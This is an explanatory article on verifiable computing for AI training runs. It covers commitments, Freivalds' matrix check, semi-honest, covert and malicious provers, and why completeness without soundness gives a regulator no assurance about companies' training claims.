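# Semi-honest and malicious provers in verifiable computing: what a completeness guarantee promises

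## Proofs of computation and the parties to them

Verifiable computing is the study of how one party can check a computation that another party carried out. The party who did the work reports a result together with evidence that it is correct. Cryptographers call this evidence a proof, although it usually leaves a small, calculable chance of error. Checking it should take far less effort than repeating the computation. The two most important guarantees are completeness and soundness. Completeness guarantees that an honest party, one who follows the rules and makes a true claim, will have that claim accepted. Soundness protects the party doing the checking, since a false claim will almost certainly fail, whatever its maker does. The subject developed in theoretical computer science and found practical uses in blockchains, and in recent years researchers have tried to extend it to the training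 of neural networks.

Suppose a company releases a language model and declares that it trained the model on a listed collection of text, using 9 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. The number matters legally because the EU's AI Act sets a threshold of around 10²⁵ operations for general-purpose models with systemic risk. A regulator may wonder whether the true figure was higher, or whether the company left some text off its list. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang (2026), in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, point out that enforcing such rules depends on trainers' own reports, because there is no technical way to check them.

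In principle, the regulator could train the model again and compare the results. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud ruled this out as a routine measure in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023) because a government would need as much computing power for its audits as all AI developers combined. Hardware noise also keeps two runs of the same procedure from ending in exactly the same model. Yonadav Shavit had already pointed out in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) that the company might be able to construct a false training history that ends in exactly the same model. Re-running that history would then appear to confirm it.

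### Prover, verifier, statement and witness

The company is called the *prover* and the regulator is called the *verifier*. An auditor or a customer who pays for training can also be the verifier.

The *statement* is the exact public claim that the prover wants the verifier to accept. It must be true or false of a definite computation, such as "This model results from running this training program on this data, starting from these initial weights." "We trained this model responsibly" is too vague. Woodcock, Andersen and colleagues (2022) explain in *State of the Art Report* that the verifier learns only whether the prover carried out the specified computation, not whether the specification was a good one. A dangerous model can therefore have a flawless proof of training. Woodcock and colleagues also make it a requirement of the problem that nobody assumes the prover follows the protocol.

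The *witness* is the private information that makes the statement true. Here it consists of the weights, the training text and the intermediate results. Choi and colleagues use a series of checkpoints as their witness. These are copies of the weights that developers already save at intervals during a large run. Their verifier receives all of this and has to keep it confidential, which a company may well refuse. The witness is also large. For a model with 405 billion weights, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues put one copy at about 810 gigabytes, so copies from a hundred consecutive steps fill 81 terabytes.

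### A training run as a chain of steps

A neural network's behavior depends on its weights, a very long list of numbers. Training usually begins with random ones. At each step the training program takes a small portion of the data, called a batch, measures how badly the present weights predict it, and nudges the weights in a direction that reduces the error. Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, write one step as

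f(θᵢ, sᵢ, dᵢ) = (θᵢ₊₁, sᵢ₊₁)

Here θᵢ denotes the weights before the step, dᵢ the batch, and f the declared update rule. The optimizer state, sᵢ, consists of running quantities, such as averages of earlier adjustments, that the program carries forward. A run applies f repeatedly, each time to the output of the previous step, and the last set of weights is the model the company releases. To cover the declared amount of computation as well, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose a running counter to which each step adds its own operations, with a check at every step that the total is still under the declared limit.

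Some proofs of computation let a verifier test one step without repeating the whole computation. *ReplayAudit* (2026) describes a scheme for a client who pays a provider to fine-tune (further train) an existing language model. The provider saves the complete state every g steps. To test a particular step, the auditor loads the last state saved before it and re-runs the training from there. If g is 100 and the auditor picks step 250, the auditor loads the state saved after step 200 and repeats 50 steps.

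If each training step follows correctly from the one before and the starting point is right, the released model is what the declared procedure produces. One incorrect step is enough to break this guarantee. If the company makes an undeclared update at step 250 and follows the rules from then on, every later step will pass its own test but build on weights that the declared procedure never produced.

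### Commitments

Testing a few links is of little use if the company can rewrite its records after learning which links the verifier has picked. The company therefore first makes a *commitment* by publishing a short digest that fixes a value without revealing it. It usually computes the digest with a cryptographic hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string. Finding two files with the same string is computationally infeasible, so the company can later produce only the file it started with. If an outsider might guess the contents, the company adds random padding before hashing so that the outsider cannot confirm the guess by hashing it.

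To commit to a large collection, the company hashes each item, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until a single digest remains, called the Merkle root. To show later that one batch belongs to a committed collection of a million batches, the company reveals only that batch and about twenty digests along the path to the root, so the rest of the data stays private.

In the design of Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, the company publishes one digest of the training specification, the data and the initial weights before training starts, then adds further digests at every step. This timing partly addresses Shavit's difficulty, because a company that fixed its data and initial weights in advance has much less room to invent a convenient history afterwards.

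### A small check worked in full

Much of the arithmetic in a training step is matrix multiplication, and in 1977 Rūsiņš Freivalds found a fast way to check matrix products. Thaler (2023), in *Proofs, Arguments, and Zero-Knowledge*, uses Freivalds's algorithm as a first example of a probabilistic proof system, in which the verifier makes random choices and accepts a small risk of error.

The prover sends a matrix C and claims that it is the product AB. The verifier picks a random vector r, multiplies B by r, then multiplies A by the result. The verifier accepts if the resulting vector, A(Br), equals Cr.

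Take A with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B with rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The true product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). Suppose the prover claims (19, 22) and (43, 51) instead, which is wrong by one in the bottom right corner. If each entry of r is 0 or 1, there are four equally likely vectors:

| r | Br | A(Br) | Cr, for the false C | Result for the false C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | passes |
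| (1, 0) | (5, 7) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | passes |
| (0, 1) | (6, 8) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | fails |
| (1, 1) | (11, 15) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | fails |

The true product passes in all four cases because matrix multiplication is associative, so (AB)r and A(Br) are the same vector. The false product fails whenever the second entry of r is 1, since that entry multiplies the column with the error in it. The verifier therefore catches the error half the time.

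*A Simplified Proof For The Application Of Freivalds' Technique* (2009) shows that, with a random vector r of zeros and ones, the chance of missing an error is also at most one half for matrices of any size. If C is wrong, some row of the difference between AB and C has a nonzero entry, say in column j. With the other entries of r fixed, changing the j-th from 0 to 1 changes that row's product with r by a nonzero amount, so at most one of the two values can make the product zero and hide the error.

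A single round is a weak check, but the verifier can repeat it with fresh random vectors. After k rounds, the chance of missing a false product is at most 2⁻ᵏ (Raskhodnikova, 2022, *Randomness in Computing*). For the false claim above, twenty rounds reduce that chance to 1 in 1,048,576. The true product still passes every time.

For two-by-two matrices, one round of checking takes twelve multiplications, while computing the product takes only eight. Checking takes less work than computing when the matrices are large. With 10,000 rows and columns, twenty rounds take about 6 × 10⁹ multiplications, while the standard method of computing the product takes 10¹². The verifier can also draw the entries of r from a larger set. *Maverick* (2026), a system for checking the answers of language models, does its arithmetic in a finite field, such as the whole numbers modulo a large prime, so a false product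 passes a single round with probability at most one divided by the size of the field. If B is a single column, however, checking the result takes about as much work as computing it.

The prover has to fix C before the verifier draws r. A prover that knew r would be (1, 0) could put any numbers in the second column of C without risk. For the same reason, the company commits to its training records before the verifier chooses a step to test.

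All of these figures assume exact arithmetic. Training hardware rounds its results, so A(Br) and Cr can differ slightly even when the product is right. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list an equally efficient check for rounded arithmetic as an open problem. Their verifier picks entries of the product at random and checks each one separately. With 4,605 entries, the chance of missing a fault that affects at least one percent of the product is about 10⁻²⁰. A single wrong entry in a product with a thousand rows and columns would escape a sample of that size more than 99 times in 100, whereas each round of Freivalds' check would catch it at least half the time.

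In this example, *completeness* means that a prover that reports the true product and follows the procedure passes. *Soundness* means that a prover that reports a false product is very unlikely to pass, whatever it does. *Zero knowledge* means that the verifier learns nothing from the proof except that the claim is true. Freivalds' check does not provide zero knowledge, because the verifier needs A, B and C to do the multiplications. If B held a company's weights, the company would have revealed them to the verifier.

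### Where the ideas came from

The general theory dates from 1985, when Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff, and independently László Babai, described *interactive proofs*, in which a prover tries to convince a verifier through a conversation. The prover may have unlimited computing power. The verifier has modest power, does not trust the prover, and asks questions that depend on random choices. Thaler attributes the strength of the method to the prover's inability to predict the next question. A transcript of the conversation need not convince a third party, who cannot tell whether the prover knew the questions in advance. Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff also introduced zero knowledge in their 1985 work.

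By the early 1990s theorists had shown that a weak verifier could check very hard computations in this way, but the prover had to do an impractical amount of work. According to Thaler, a naive implementation of the prover would have taken trillions of years, even for a very short computation. A protocol that Goldwasser, Yael Tauman Kalai and Guy Rothblum published in 2008 reduced the prover's work to a realistic level for a broad class of computations, while the verifier needed little more time than it takes to read the input. That made *delegated computation* a sensible goal, in which a business could send its data and a program to a cloud provider and get back an answer with a proof attached.

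Training takes much more computation than the tasks these methods were built for. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite an earlier system that needs up to 15 minutes to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion weights, and a frontier training run involves millions of passes, forward and backward, through much larger models. In June 2026, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimated that a deployable proof of concept for whole runs was about three years away. Liu and Sharma used a less computationally demanding method that combines compact fingerprints of the weights with occasional re-runs of single steps. In their tests on a model with two billion weights, keeping the records made training take at most 1.19 times as long.

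## Honest, semi-honest, covert, rational and malicious parties

The value of a proof of training depends on how its prover might behave. Cryptographers have standard names for the possibilities, most of them from *secure multi-party computation*, the study of how parties that do not trust one another can compute something together from private data. Asharov (2014), in *Foundations of Secure Computation*, gives the example of two hospitals that want to run a study on their combined patient records, but either could face criminal penalties for disclosing its records. Both hospitals want the right answer (correctness), and neither wants the other to learn anything beyond it (privacy).

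If the hospitals both trusted a third party, they could send it their records, and it could do the calculation and send back the result. A protocol counts as secure if an attacker can achieve no more against it than they could if the hospitals used this trusted party instead. How hard that is to guarantee depends on what the attacker is allowed to do.

### The kinds of party

An *honest* party follows the protocol and keeps only its prescribed output. A *semi-honest* party also follows the protocol exactly, but it keeps its random numbers and every message it receives, and tries to learn more from them than it should. It is also called "honest-but-curious" or "passive". In Goldreich's *Secure Multi-Party Computation* (1998), honest and semi-honest parties send the same messages and differ only in what they do with their records. Goldreich considered the semi-honest model realistic in many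 settings, because altering a program deep inside a complex application can be harder than copying the data that passes through it.

A *malicious* or "active" party may do anything that its computing power allows, such as sending false messages, using numbers that are not random, or stopping halfway. The term applies whatever the party's motive. According to lecture notes from the University of Illinois, semi-honest security has to hold only against the protocol's own program, while malicious security has to hold against every program that runs in a feasible time. A protocol may therefore tolerate fewer malicious parties than semi-honest ones. Asharov analyzes a 1988 protocol by Michael Ben-Or, Shafi Goldwasser and Avi Wigderson that withstands semi-honest parties if they make up less than half of the total, but malicious parties only if they make up less than a third. With twelve participants,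 that means up to five semi-honest parties or three malicious ones.

No protocol can stop a malicious party from refusing to take part, using a different input from the one it received, or quitting early. Goldreich therefore allows all three even in the imaginary setting with a trusted third party.

Aumann and Lindell (2010), in *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, introduced a type of party between semi-honest and malicious. They argued that companies and governments are often willing to cheat, but not if they are likely to be caught and embarrassed. A *covert* party cheats only if the risk of detection is low enough. If its strategy would let it cheat successfully with probability p, the honest parties must detect it with probability at least ε × p, where ε is a number between 0 and 1 called the deterrence factor. The requirement scales with p because cheating can be detected only in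 runs where it happens. For example, if a party cheats in one run out of a hundred and ε is one half, the honest parties must detect it in at least one run out of two hundred.

The guarantee applies to every attacker, including one that does not care about being caught, but undetected cheating can still cause harm. The protocol must also produce the accusation itself, and unusual behavior alone is not always enough to support one. If a party is supposed to send a random bit but always sends 1, a single run cannot reveal this, because an honest party sends 1 half the time. In the basic model, an accusation also does not convince an outsider such as a judge. *Calling Out Cheaters* solves this problem with a certificate that can be published.

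A *rational* party does whatever benefits it most, given the rewards and penalties. Aumann and Lindell suggest a similar idea when they remark that a cheat may weigh the risk of detection against the benefits. Unlike a covert party, which accepts risk only up to a limit, a rational party will accept more risk if the gain is larger.

### Why the semi-honest model is about privacy

A semi-honest party sends correct messages, so it cannot spoil the result. Lindell (2017), in *How To Simulate It*, states two requirements for a protocol that computes a deterministic function. The first is that the parties' outputs are correct, except with negligible probability. With semi-honest parties, this depends entirely on the protocol's design. The second is privacy, which a semi-honest party can still threaten because it may learn something from correct messages.

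Cryptographers make "learns nothing more" precise with a *simulator*. A party's view of a run consists of its input, its random numbers and the messages it received. The simulator is an algorithm that takes only the party's input and output and produces a view that no efficient test can distinguish from a real one. If such an algorithm exists, the party could have produced the messages on its own, so it learned nothing from them beyond its output.

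Suppose two people each hold a whole number and want to know the sum, so each sends their number to the other. A simulator given the first person's number, 7, and the sum, 12, can compute that the incoming message was 5, so this protocol is private. If they instead want to know only which number is larger, the same protocol is not private. A simulator given that the first person's number is 7 and is the larger one cannot determine whether the incoming message was 2 or 6, so the message reveals information that the output does not.

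A protocol that is secure in this sense can fail completely if a party deviates from it slightly. Lindell's example is *oblivious transfer*, in which a sender holds two secret bits and a receiver should learn one of them, without the sender learning which. The receiver prepares two values, one that it can unlock and one that it cannot, and the sender uses them to mask the two bits. If the receiver instead prepares two values that it can unlock, it learns both bits, and the sender cannot detect this.

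### Why a semi-honest prover is no test of a proof

In verifiable computing, the main worry is that the prover's result is wrong. An assumption that the prover is semi-honest removes that worry before any checking starts:

1. A semi-honest prover follows the protocol exactly.
2. The protocol includes doing the declared computation and reporting the result.
3. The reported result is therefore correct, and the prover's statement is true.
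4. Soundness is a guarantee about false statements only.
5. A semi-honest prover therefore gives the verifier nothing to catch.

Lindell draws the same conclusion about zero-knowledge proofs. If all parties are semi-honest, the prover can just say that the statement is correct, since it would say so only if that were true. Commitments are equally easy, because a party can keep its value to itself and announce it later, and a semi-honest party will always announce the original value.

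A verifier that accepts every claim without checking it has perfect completeness, because every honest prover passes. It also keeps the prover's secrets safe, because it learns nothing except the claim. Against a semi-honest prover it never makes a mistake, so a regulator facing a semi-honest company could replace the proof system with a signed declaration. A security result that assumes a semi-honest prover therefore cannot be used to tell a working proof system from one that checks nothing.

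The argument depends on premises 1 and 2, and some provers seem to fit them only partly.

Suppose an honest company's chip makes an error at step 250 of a training run. The company meant to follow the protocol, but the definition concerns the messages a party sends, and the faulty chip produced a message the protocol doesn't prescribe. Premise 1 therefore fails, and there is an error for the verifier to catch. This means a proof can be useful even to a customer who fully trusts the provider but not its machines.

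However, accidental errors are easier to catch than deliberate ones. If the verifier in Freivalds' check always used the vector (1, 1), the check would compare the sums of the rows. It would catch an isolated hardware fault, because a single wrong entry changes the sum of its row. But a prover that knew the vector could pass the check by making two errors that cancel out, such as a row (44, 49) in place of (43, 50).

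A company might also follow the protocol on inputs of its own choosing. For example, it might remove some embarrassing texts from its collection, commit to the rest, and train on exactly those. Strictly speaking, a semi-honest party has to use the input it received. Goldreich defines an *augmented semi-honest* party, which may choose a different input at the start and may quit at any point, but otherwise follows the rules. Hazay and Lindell (2010), in *A Note on the Relation between the Definitions of Security*, found another reason to allow the change of input. Under the usual definitions, a protocol that is secure against malicious parties is not always secure against semi-honest ones, but it is if semi-honest parties may change their inputs too.

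Removing texts in this way does not make the company's statement false, so a correctness proof would not detect it. The statement is about the committed texts, and the model did result from training on them. A regulator may have wanted to know about the texts the company removed, but that would require a different statement. If the company had trained on the removed texts as well and then committed to the shorter list, its statement would be false, and it would have broken the protocol. An augmented semi-honest party must also draw its random numbers properly. If the protocol calls for random initial weights, a company that tries fifty sets and keeps the most convenient one is not semi-honest in either sense.

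Suppose a client pays a provider for 1,000 steps of fine-tuning. The provider runs 900 but reports 1,000, only because it wants to save electricity, not to harm the client. The definitions ignore motive, so skipping the steps makes the provider a malicious party, even though its reasons may be those of a covert or rational one. Only soundness protects the client from the false report.

A prover can skip work and still make a true statement. If it has already computed the matrix product AB for another customer, it can send the stored result C without multiplying anything. The claim that C equals AB is still true, so Freivalds' check accepts it. The check would not detect a false claim that the prover had redone the multiplication, because it tests only whether C equals AB.

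A design that assumes a semi-honest prover thus assumes no broken chips or skipped steps, as well as no fraud. Of the three cases, the argument still holds only for changed inputs, because the statement remains true.

### How a compiler forces semi-honest behavior

In *How to Play Any Mental Game* (1987), Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson showed that parties can securely compute any joint function as long as a majority of them are honest. Part of their method is a *compiler*, which turns a protocol secure against semi-honest parties into one secure against malicious parties. At every step, each party proves in zero knowledge that it computed its messages as the protocol specifies (Bar-Ilan University lecture slides, 2015).

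A sender can prove that a message is correct because a fixed rule determines each message from the sender's input, its random numbers and the messages it has received so far. "This message is correct" is then a precise statement, with the sender's input and random numbers as the witness. The sender wants to keep the witness secret, so the proof has to be zero-knowledge. In Goldreich's account of the two-party version, the compiled protocol has three phases.

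1. *Input commitment.* Each party commits to its input and proves that it knows the committed value. It can still choose a false input, but the choice cannot depend on the other party's input, and it cannot change its mind later.
2. *Coin generation.* The parties produce each random bit together. The party that needs the bit commits to a bit of its own, and the other party replies openly with a second bit. The result is 0 if the two bits agree and 1 if they differ. The first party keeps the result secret but gives the other a commitment to it, with a proof that the commitment is correct. As long as one of the two parties picks its bit at random, the other cannot steer the result.
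3. *Protocol emulation.* The parties now run the original protocol. With each message, the sender proves in zero knowledge that the message follows from its committed input, its committed random numbers and the messages so far. If the proof fails, the receiver stops the protocol.

The compiler stops the cheating receiver in oblivious transfer. The original protocol tells the receiver to draw one of its two values at random in a way that leaves it unable to unlock that value. After the second phase, the receiver's committed random numbers determine what that value must be. If the receiver prepared the value differently, it would not match, and the receiver would have to prove a false statement to continue.

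Soundness limits how often a malicious sender can get a wrong message accepted. In his security proof, Goldreich compares the probability p that the sender's proof passes with the soundness error μ, the largest probability with which a false statement can pass. If p is greater than μ, the statement must be true, so the message is the one a semi-honest party would have sent. If p is at most μ, the message may be wrong, but it is accepted too rarely to noticeably affect the outcome.

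In the compiled protocol, completeness ensures that honest parties' proofs pass, so the protocol does not stop needlessly. Zero knowledge prevents the added proofs from leaking the inputs that the original protocol kept private. If receivers accepted every proof without checking it, both properties would still hold, but a malicious party could again send any message it liked, because nobody would check its messages against the commitments.

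A malicious party in the compiled protocol can still choose its input and can still quit, so the compiler reduces it to an augmented semi-honest party. The added protection makes the protocol much less efficient. Goldreich presents these general results as evidence that solutions exist and does not recommend using them in practice. The inefficiency of protocols secure against malicious parties was also one of Aumann and Lindell's reasons for defining covert parties. In their more efficient protocol, one party prepares several encrypted copies of the computation, and the other opens all but one to inspect them. Their formula gives a deterrence factor of one half with three copies and about nine tenths with ten, if a second setting, which controls how the protocol splits each input bit, equals the number of copies.

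A proof of training resembles the compiler's third phase, with a single party doing all the computing from its committed data and initial weights.

### Who is semi-honest in a proof of training

Papers on zero-knowledge proofs of training often use the word "semi-honest", but usually to describe the auditor, so a paper that uses it may still allow for a trainer who cheats.

Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, describe a system for proving how well a committed language model performs on data that an auditor chooses. They require soundness against a malicious trainer, which need not follow the training procedure or the protocol. The trainer may substitute weaker weights, change the declared architecture, adapt the model after seeing the auditor's data, or claim a score that the model did not achieve. They require zero knowledge against a semi-honest auditor, which carries out the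 checks and reports the verdict correctly but may try to recover the weights, the model's intermediate values or the private training data from what it sees. They take this division of roles from a paper on proofs of training by Garg and colleagues (2023).

*PAC to the Future* (Repetto, Sheybani et al., 2026) makes the same division for a different task. A client pays a server to run computations, including training two simple kinds of machine-learning model. The server must add a certain amount of random noise to protect the people in the data. The server is the malicious prover, which may deviate from the protocol or alter information. The client is the semi-honest verifier, which follows the protocol but tries to deduce as much as it can from what it receives.

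In both papers, "semi-honest" describes a threat to the trainer's or server's secrets. Both protect against false claims by assuming that the prover is malicious. If a paper assumed a semi-honest trainer instead, its security result would give a regulator no assurance that the trainer's claims were true.

The assumption about the auditor also carries a risk, mainly for the trainer. Goldreich notes that a semi-honest party corresponds to what the zero-knowledge literature calls an "honest verifier". Repetto and colleagues, for example, rely on the client to supply proper random numbers, though they mention generating them inside the proof if the client might be malicious too. The standard definition of zero knowledge, as Lindell presents it, is stricter because it protects the prover's secrets even from a verifier that deviates from the protocol. A company that suspects its auditor of choosing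 questions to extract trade secrets would need this stricter guarantee. Even that would not stop an auditor from lying about the verdict, a possibility that Liang and colleagues exclude by assumption.

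## What a completeness guarantee says

Every proof system includes a program for the verifier, V, and a program for an honest prover, P, known as the *prescribed prover*. Completeness is a condition on what happens when V and P interact. If x is the statement and c is the completeness error, the condition is:

For every true statement x, Pr[V accepts x after interacting with P] ≥ 1 − c

This means that for every true statement, if the prover runs P and the verifier runs V, the verifier accepts with probability at least 1 minus c. If c is 0.5%, an honest prover can expect to pass at least 995 times in 1,000. Thaler gives the same definition with different symbols. Woodcock and colleagues use c for the probability of acceptance, so in their notation a higher c is better.

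### Which statements and provers it covers

Completeness must hold for every true statement, so a low average rejection rate is not enough. Suppose 100 honest companies submit models to a check. Ninety-nine always pass, but one company's model is sensitive to rounding and fails half the time. The average rejection rate is 0.5%, but the completeness error is 50%, because the guarantee has to hold for that company's statement too.

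A completeness theorem can cover only some statements. *zkDL* (Sun, Bai and colleagues, 2023) describes a zero-knowledge proof of training for neural networks and proves that the verifier accepts an honest prover with probability 1, provided that certain numbers inside the network fit into a fixed number of bits. The theorem doesn't cover an honest prover whose numbers grow too large, though this never happened in the paper's experiments.

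Completeness also covers only one prover, the prescribed prover P. Goldreich (2008) points out in *Probabilistic Proof Systems* that the prescribed prover matters only for completeness, since soundness has to hold against every possible strategy. If a company trained its model exactly as declared but its proof software has a bug, the company is not running P, and the verifier may reject its true statement without violating completeness.

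| | Prover runs P | Prover does something else |
|---|---|---|
| True statement | Completeness: V accepts with probability at least 1 − c | No guarantee |
| False statement | Soundness applies | Soundness applies |

The probability comes from V's random choices during the check, and from P's if it makes any. It does not measure how often companies tell the truth, so a completeness error of 0.5% does not mean that 99.5% of accepted claims are true.

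The completeness guarantee also requires the verifier to run V, since a hostile auditor could reject an honest company. *OVIG* (2026), a scheme in which a committee checks randomly chosen parts of a provider's training run, explicitly assumes that most committee members are honest and follow the procedure.

Completeness does not limit how much work P has to do, as Goldreich also notes. He considers it crucial for cryptographic uses that P can work efficiently when it has some extra information, such as a record of the computation. A trainer has such a record, but proving time still varies widely between methods. For a network with 10 million weights, Sun and colleagues needed 49 seconds per training step to build a proof with the traditional sequential method, and 0.86 seconds per step when they combined the proofs of 1,024 steps. A company could not predict from a completeness theorem alone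 which of these proving times to expect.

### A verifier that accepts everything

A verifier that accepts every claim without looking at the proof meets the completeness condition with c = 0.

A verifier can also do all the prescribed arithmetic and still be useless. Suppose the verifier in Freivalds' check always uses the vector (0, 0). It multiplies the matrices by this vector and gets zeros on both sides every time, so it never rejects an honest prover, but it would accept any matrix as the product. More generally, turning some of a verifier's rejections into acceptances never makes completeness worse.

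Acceptance is evidence for a claim only if true claims pass more often than false ones. Completeness guarantees how often true claims pass, at a minimum, without limiting how often false ones do. A regulator who knows only that a check has perfect completeness cannot rule out that it accepts every claim, so they learn nothing from an acceptance.

Soundness alone is as easy to achieve as completeness alone, because a verifier that rejects everything never accepts a false claim. A useful proof system must therefore have both properties, according to lecture notes from Stanford.

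### What a rejection shows

With perfect completeness, the verifier always accepts if the statement is true and the prover follows the protocol. A rejection therefore means that the statement is false or the prover did not follow the protocol. If the completeness error c is greater than 0, the verifier may also have rejected a true statement from an honest prover by chance, which happens with probability at most c in each check.

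The rejection means only that the company failed to prove its claim. Thaler explains that a proof system for true statements does not have to supply convincing proofs that false statements are false. The company may have trained on undeclared data, but it may also have lost a checkpoint or used a faulty chip, and an investigator would still have to find out what happened.

c bounds the probability that the verifier rejects an honest company, not the probability that a rejected company is honest. Suppose companies submit 10,000 claims, of which 10% are false, and c is 0.5%. If honest companies fail at exactly that rate, the verifier rejects 45 of the 9,000 true claims. If it also rejects half of the 1,000 false ones, it rejects 545 claims, of which about 8% are true. If only 1% of claims are false, it rejects about 50 true claims and 50 false ones, so about half of the companies it rejects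 are honest. With perfect completeness, it would reject no honest company in either case.

If a rejection leads to a fine of $1 million, a completeness error of 0.5% costs an honest company up to $5,000 per audit on average. A company that makes a false claim and gets caught half the time can expect to pay $500,000, so it still has a strong reason to be honest. But if false claims always pass, only honest companies pay the fine. Schemes designed for participants who choose whatever pays best, such as *OVIG*, therefore need to keep false accusations rare as well as catch cheats.

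False accusations can also weaken the verifier. A reader commenting on Naci's *a system overview for near term low trust ии compute*, a post on the LessWrong forum, argues that a cheat could keep its deviations within ordinary noise and wait for the verifier to start ignoring anomalies after repeated false alarms. The reader offers no data, but the risk is plausible. If half the alarms concern honest companies, an auditor will find it hard to act on any one of them.

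### How small errors add up

A small completeness error becomes a large one over many audits. If an honest company fails each audit with probability c, independently of the others, the chance that it fails at least one of n audits is 1 − (1 − c)ⁿ. With c at 0.5%, this gives:

| Number of audits | Chance that an honest company fails at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% |
| 12 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 39.4% |
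| 1,000 | 99.3% |

To keep the chance of any false accusation below 1% over 1,000 audits, c would have to be about 1 in 100,000.

False alarms can also add up within a single audit. *SciCheck* (2026), a system for checking deep learning runs, divides a run into segments, re-runs a random selection of them, and measures how far each result is from the recorded weights. If such a check covered 20 segments, had a 0.5% false alarm rate per segment, and rejected the run if any segment failed, it would reject about 9.5% of honest runs. Checking more segments would catch more cheating but also reject more honest runs.

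With perfect completeness, an honest prover passes every repetition, so the verifier can repeat the check any number of times and reject after a single failure. Twenty rounds of Freivalds' check, for example, never reject an honest prover. Thaler's general definition, however, allows a completeness error of up to one third. An honest prover that passed each round with probability two thirds would pass twenty rounds in a row only about 3 times in 10,000. The verifier can instead accept if the prover passes most of the rounds. With 101 rounds, it would then reject that honest prover fewer than 4 times in 1,000.

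According to Thaler, theorists can also convert any interactive proof with a completeness error of at most one third into one with no such error (perfect completeness). He says the conversion moderately (polynomially) increases the resources the verifier needs, but may increase the prover's work by more. All the interactive proofs in his book already have perfect completeness, so he does not need the conversion there. Goldreich describes systems with perfect completeness as having one-sided error, because the verifier can make a mistake only about false statements.

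### What an acceptance shows

How much should a regulator believe a claim that the verifier has accepted? The answer depends on three numbers: the share of claims that are false to begin with (f), the completeness error (c), and the share of false claims that pass (q). If honest provers fail at exactly the rate c, Bayes' rule gives the probability that an accepted claim is false:

Pr[false, given accepted] = fq / (fq + (1 − f)(1 − c))

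Of the 10,000 claims in the earlier example, 1,000 are false. With a completeness error of 0.5%, the verifier accepts 8,955 of the 9,000 true claims.

- If all the false claims pass, the verifier accepts 9,955 claims, of which 1,000 are false. An accepted claim is false with probability of about 10%, the same as before the check.
- If half of the false claims pass, 500 of 9,455 accepted claims are false, or about 5.3%.
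- If one false claim in a thousand passes, 1 of 8,956 accepted claims is false, or about 0.011%.

Changing the completeness error makes little difference to these results:

| Share of false claims that pass | c = 0 | c = 0.5% | c = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 10.00% | 10.05% | 10.47% |
| Half | 5.26% | 5.29% | 5.52% |
| One in 1,000 | 0.0111% | 0.0112% | 0.0117% |

Reducing c from 5% to 0 lowers the probability that an accepted claim is false by less than half a percentage point. With c at 0.5%, reducing the share of false claims that pass from 100% to 0.1% makes that probability about 900 times smaller. Only soundness limits the share of false claims that pass. If they all pass, then even with perfect completeness, the probability that an accepted claim is false stays at the regulator's initial 10%.

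Freivalds' check belongs in the c = 0 column. After ten rounds, it accepts a false product with probability at most 1 in 1,024, which puts it roughly in the bottom row of the table.

More companies may also cheat if they learn that the check accepts every false claim. If half of all claims are then false, about half of the accepted claims will be false, even though the check still accepts at least 99.5% of true claims.

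### Why completeness is easier to establish

To prove completeness, a designer has to analyze only one prover, whose program the designer wrote, while proving soundness requires ruling out success for every program a cheat might write.

The completeness proof for Freivalds' check takes one line, but the soundness proof has to show how often a random vector detects an error, wherever the error is.

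The difference is larger in a protocol Goldreich presents for proving that no assignment of true and false values satisfies a given logical formula. The prover turns the formula into a long sum and sends the verifier a polynomial in each round. An honest prover can always send the correct polynomials, and the verifier then always accepts, so the proof of completeness takes only a sentence. For soundness, Goldreich has to allow for any polynomial that a cheating prover might send. He shows that a false claim can turn into a true one during a round only if the verifier's random number is one of the few points where the false polynomial and the correct one agree.

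Methods for checking machine learning show the same pattern. Liu and Sharma prove perfect completeness for their training records in one paragraph, but their soundness proof has to cover three ways of hiding an invalid update. *Data attribution* estimates how much each training example influenced a model's behavior. *Efficiently Verifiable Proofs of Data Attribution* (2025) starts its completeness argument from the fact that an honest prover passes the verifier's spot-checks, while its soundness argument needs separate cases for provers that lie about many answers and provers that lie about a few.

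A designer can also test completeness by running the honest prover. If 1,000 honest runs all pass, the rejection rate for runs of that kind is probably below 0.3%, because a check with a higher rate would accept all 1,000 less than 5% of the time. The test covers only the kinds of model and data the designer tried, so it does not establish completeness for every true statement. But it can reveal many practical faults, such as a tolerance that is too tight.

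Completeness usually needs no *hardness assumption* either, which is an assumption that nobody can solve a certain mathematical problem in a feasible time. When an honest company reveals a batch of data that it committed to earlier, the batch produces the same digest as before. If somebody found an easy way to create two files with the same digest, honest companies would still pass, but a dishonest one could commit to one batch and later reveal another.

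Liang and colleagues' soundness theorem for their evaluation of language models explicitly includes such an assumption. The theorem limits a cheating prover's chance of success to a sum of several terms. Some cover the random checks of the model's arithmetic, others cover the opening of commitments, and the last is the prover's chance of solving the discrete logarithm problem, on which the security of the commitments depends. If that problem turned out to be easy, the theorem would no longer give a useful limit on cheating, but an honest prover could still produce a proof that passes.

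### Cryptographic proofs guarantee both

Sun and colleagues prove both completeness, meaning that an honest trainer passes, and soundness, meaning that if the prover computes any operation incorrectly, the verifier accepts with only negligible probability. They call soundness "more intricate" to establish. The semi-honest party in both theorems is the verifier. A reader might still think that cryptographic proofs of training guarantee only that honest trainers pass, because completeness theorems are short and often come first, and because some wording in the field encourages that reading. For example, Sun and colleagues write that the prover's role is to strictly follow the training logic and then demonstrate that it did so. This describes what the prover is supposed to do, but their security result does not assume that it complies.

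*ZKBoost* (Melissaris, Polychroniadou and colleagues, 2026) presents a proof of training for XGBoost, a popular method that combines many decision trees. It lists completeness, knowledge soundness and zero knowledge as the properties that verifiable machine learning typically requires of a proof system. Its verification algorithm accepts a model if the training procedure produces it from the given data and rejects it otherwise. A cryptographic proof then lets the verifier confirm this result without seeing the model or the data.

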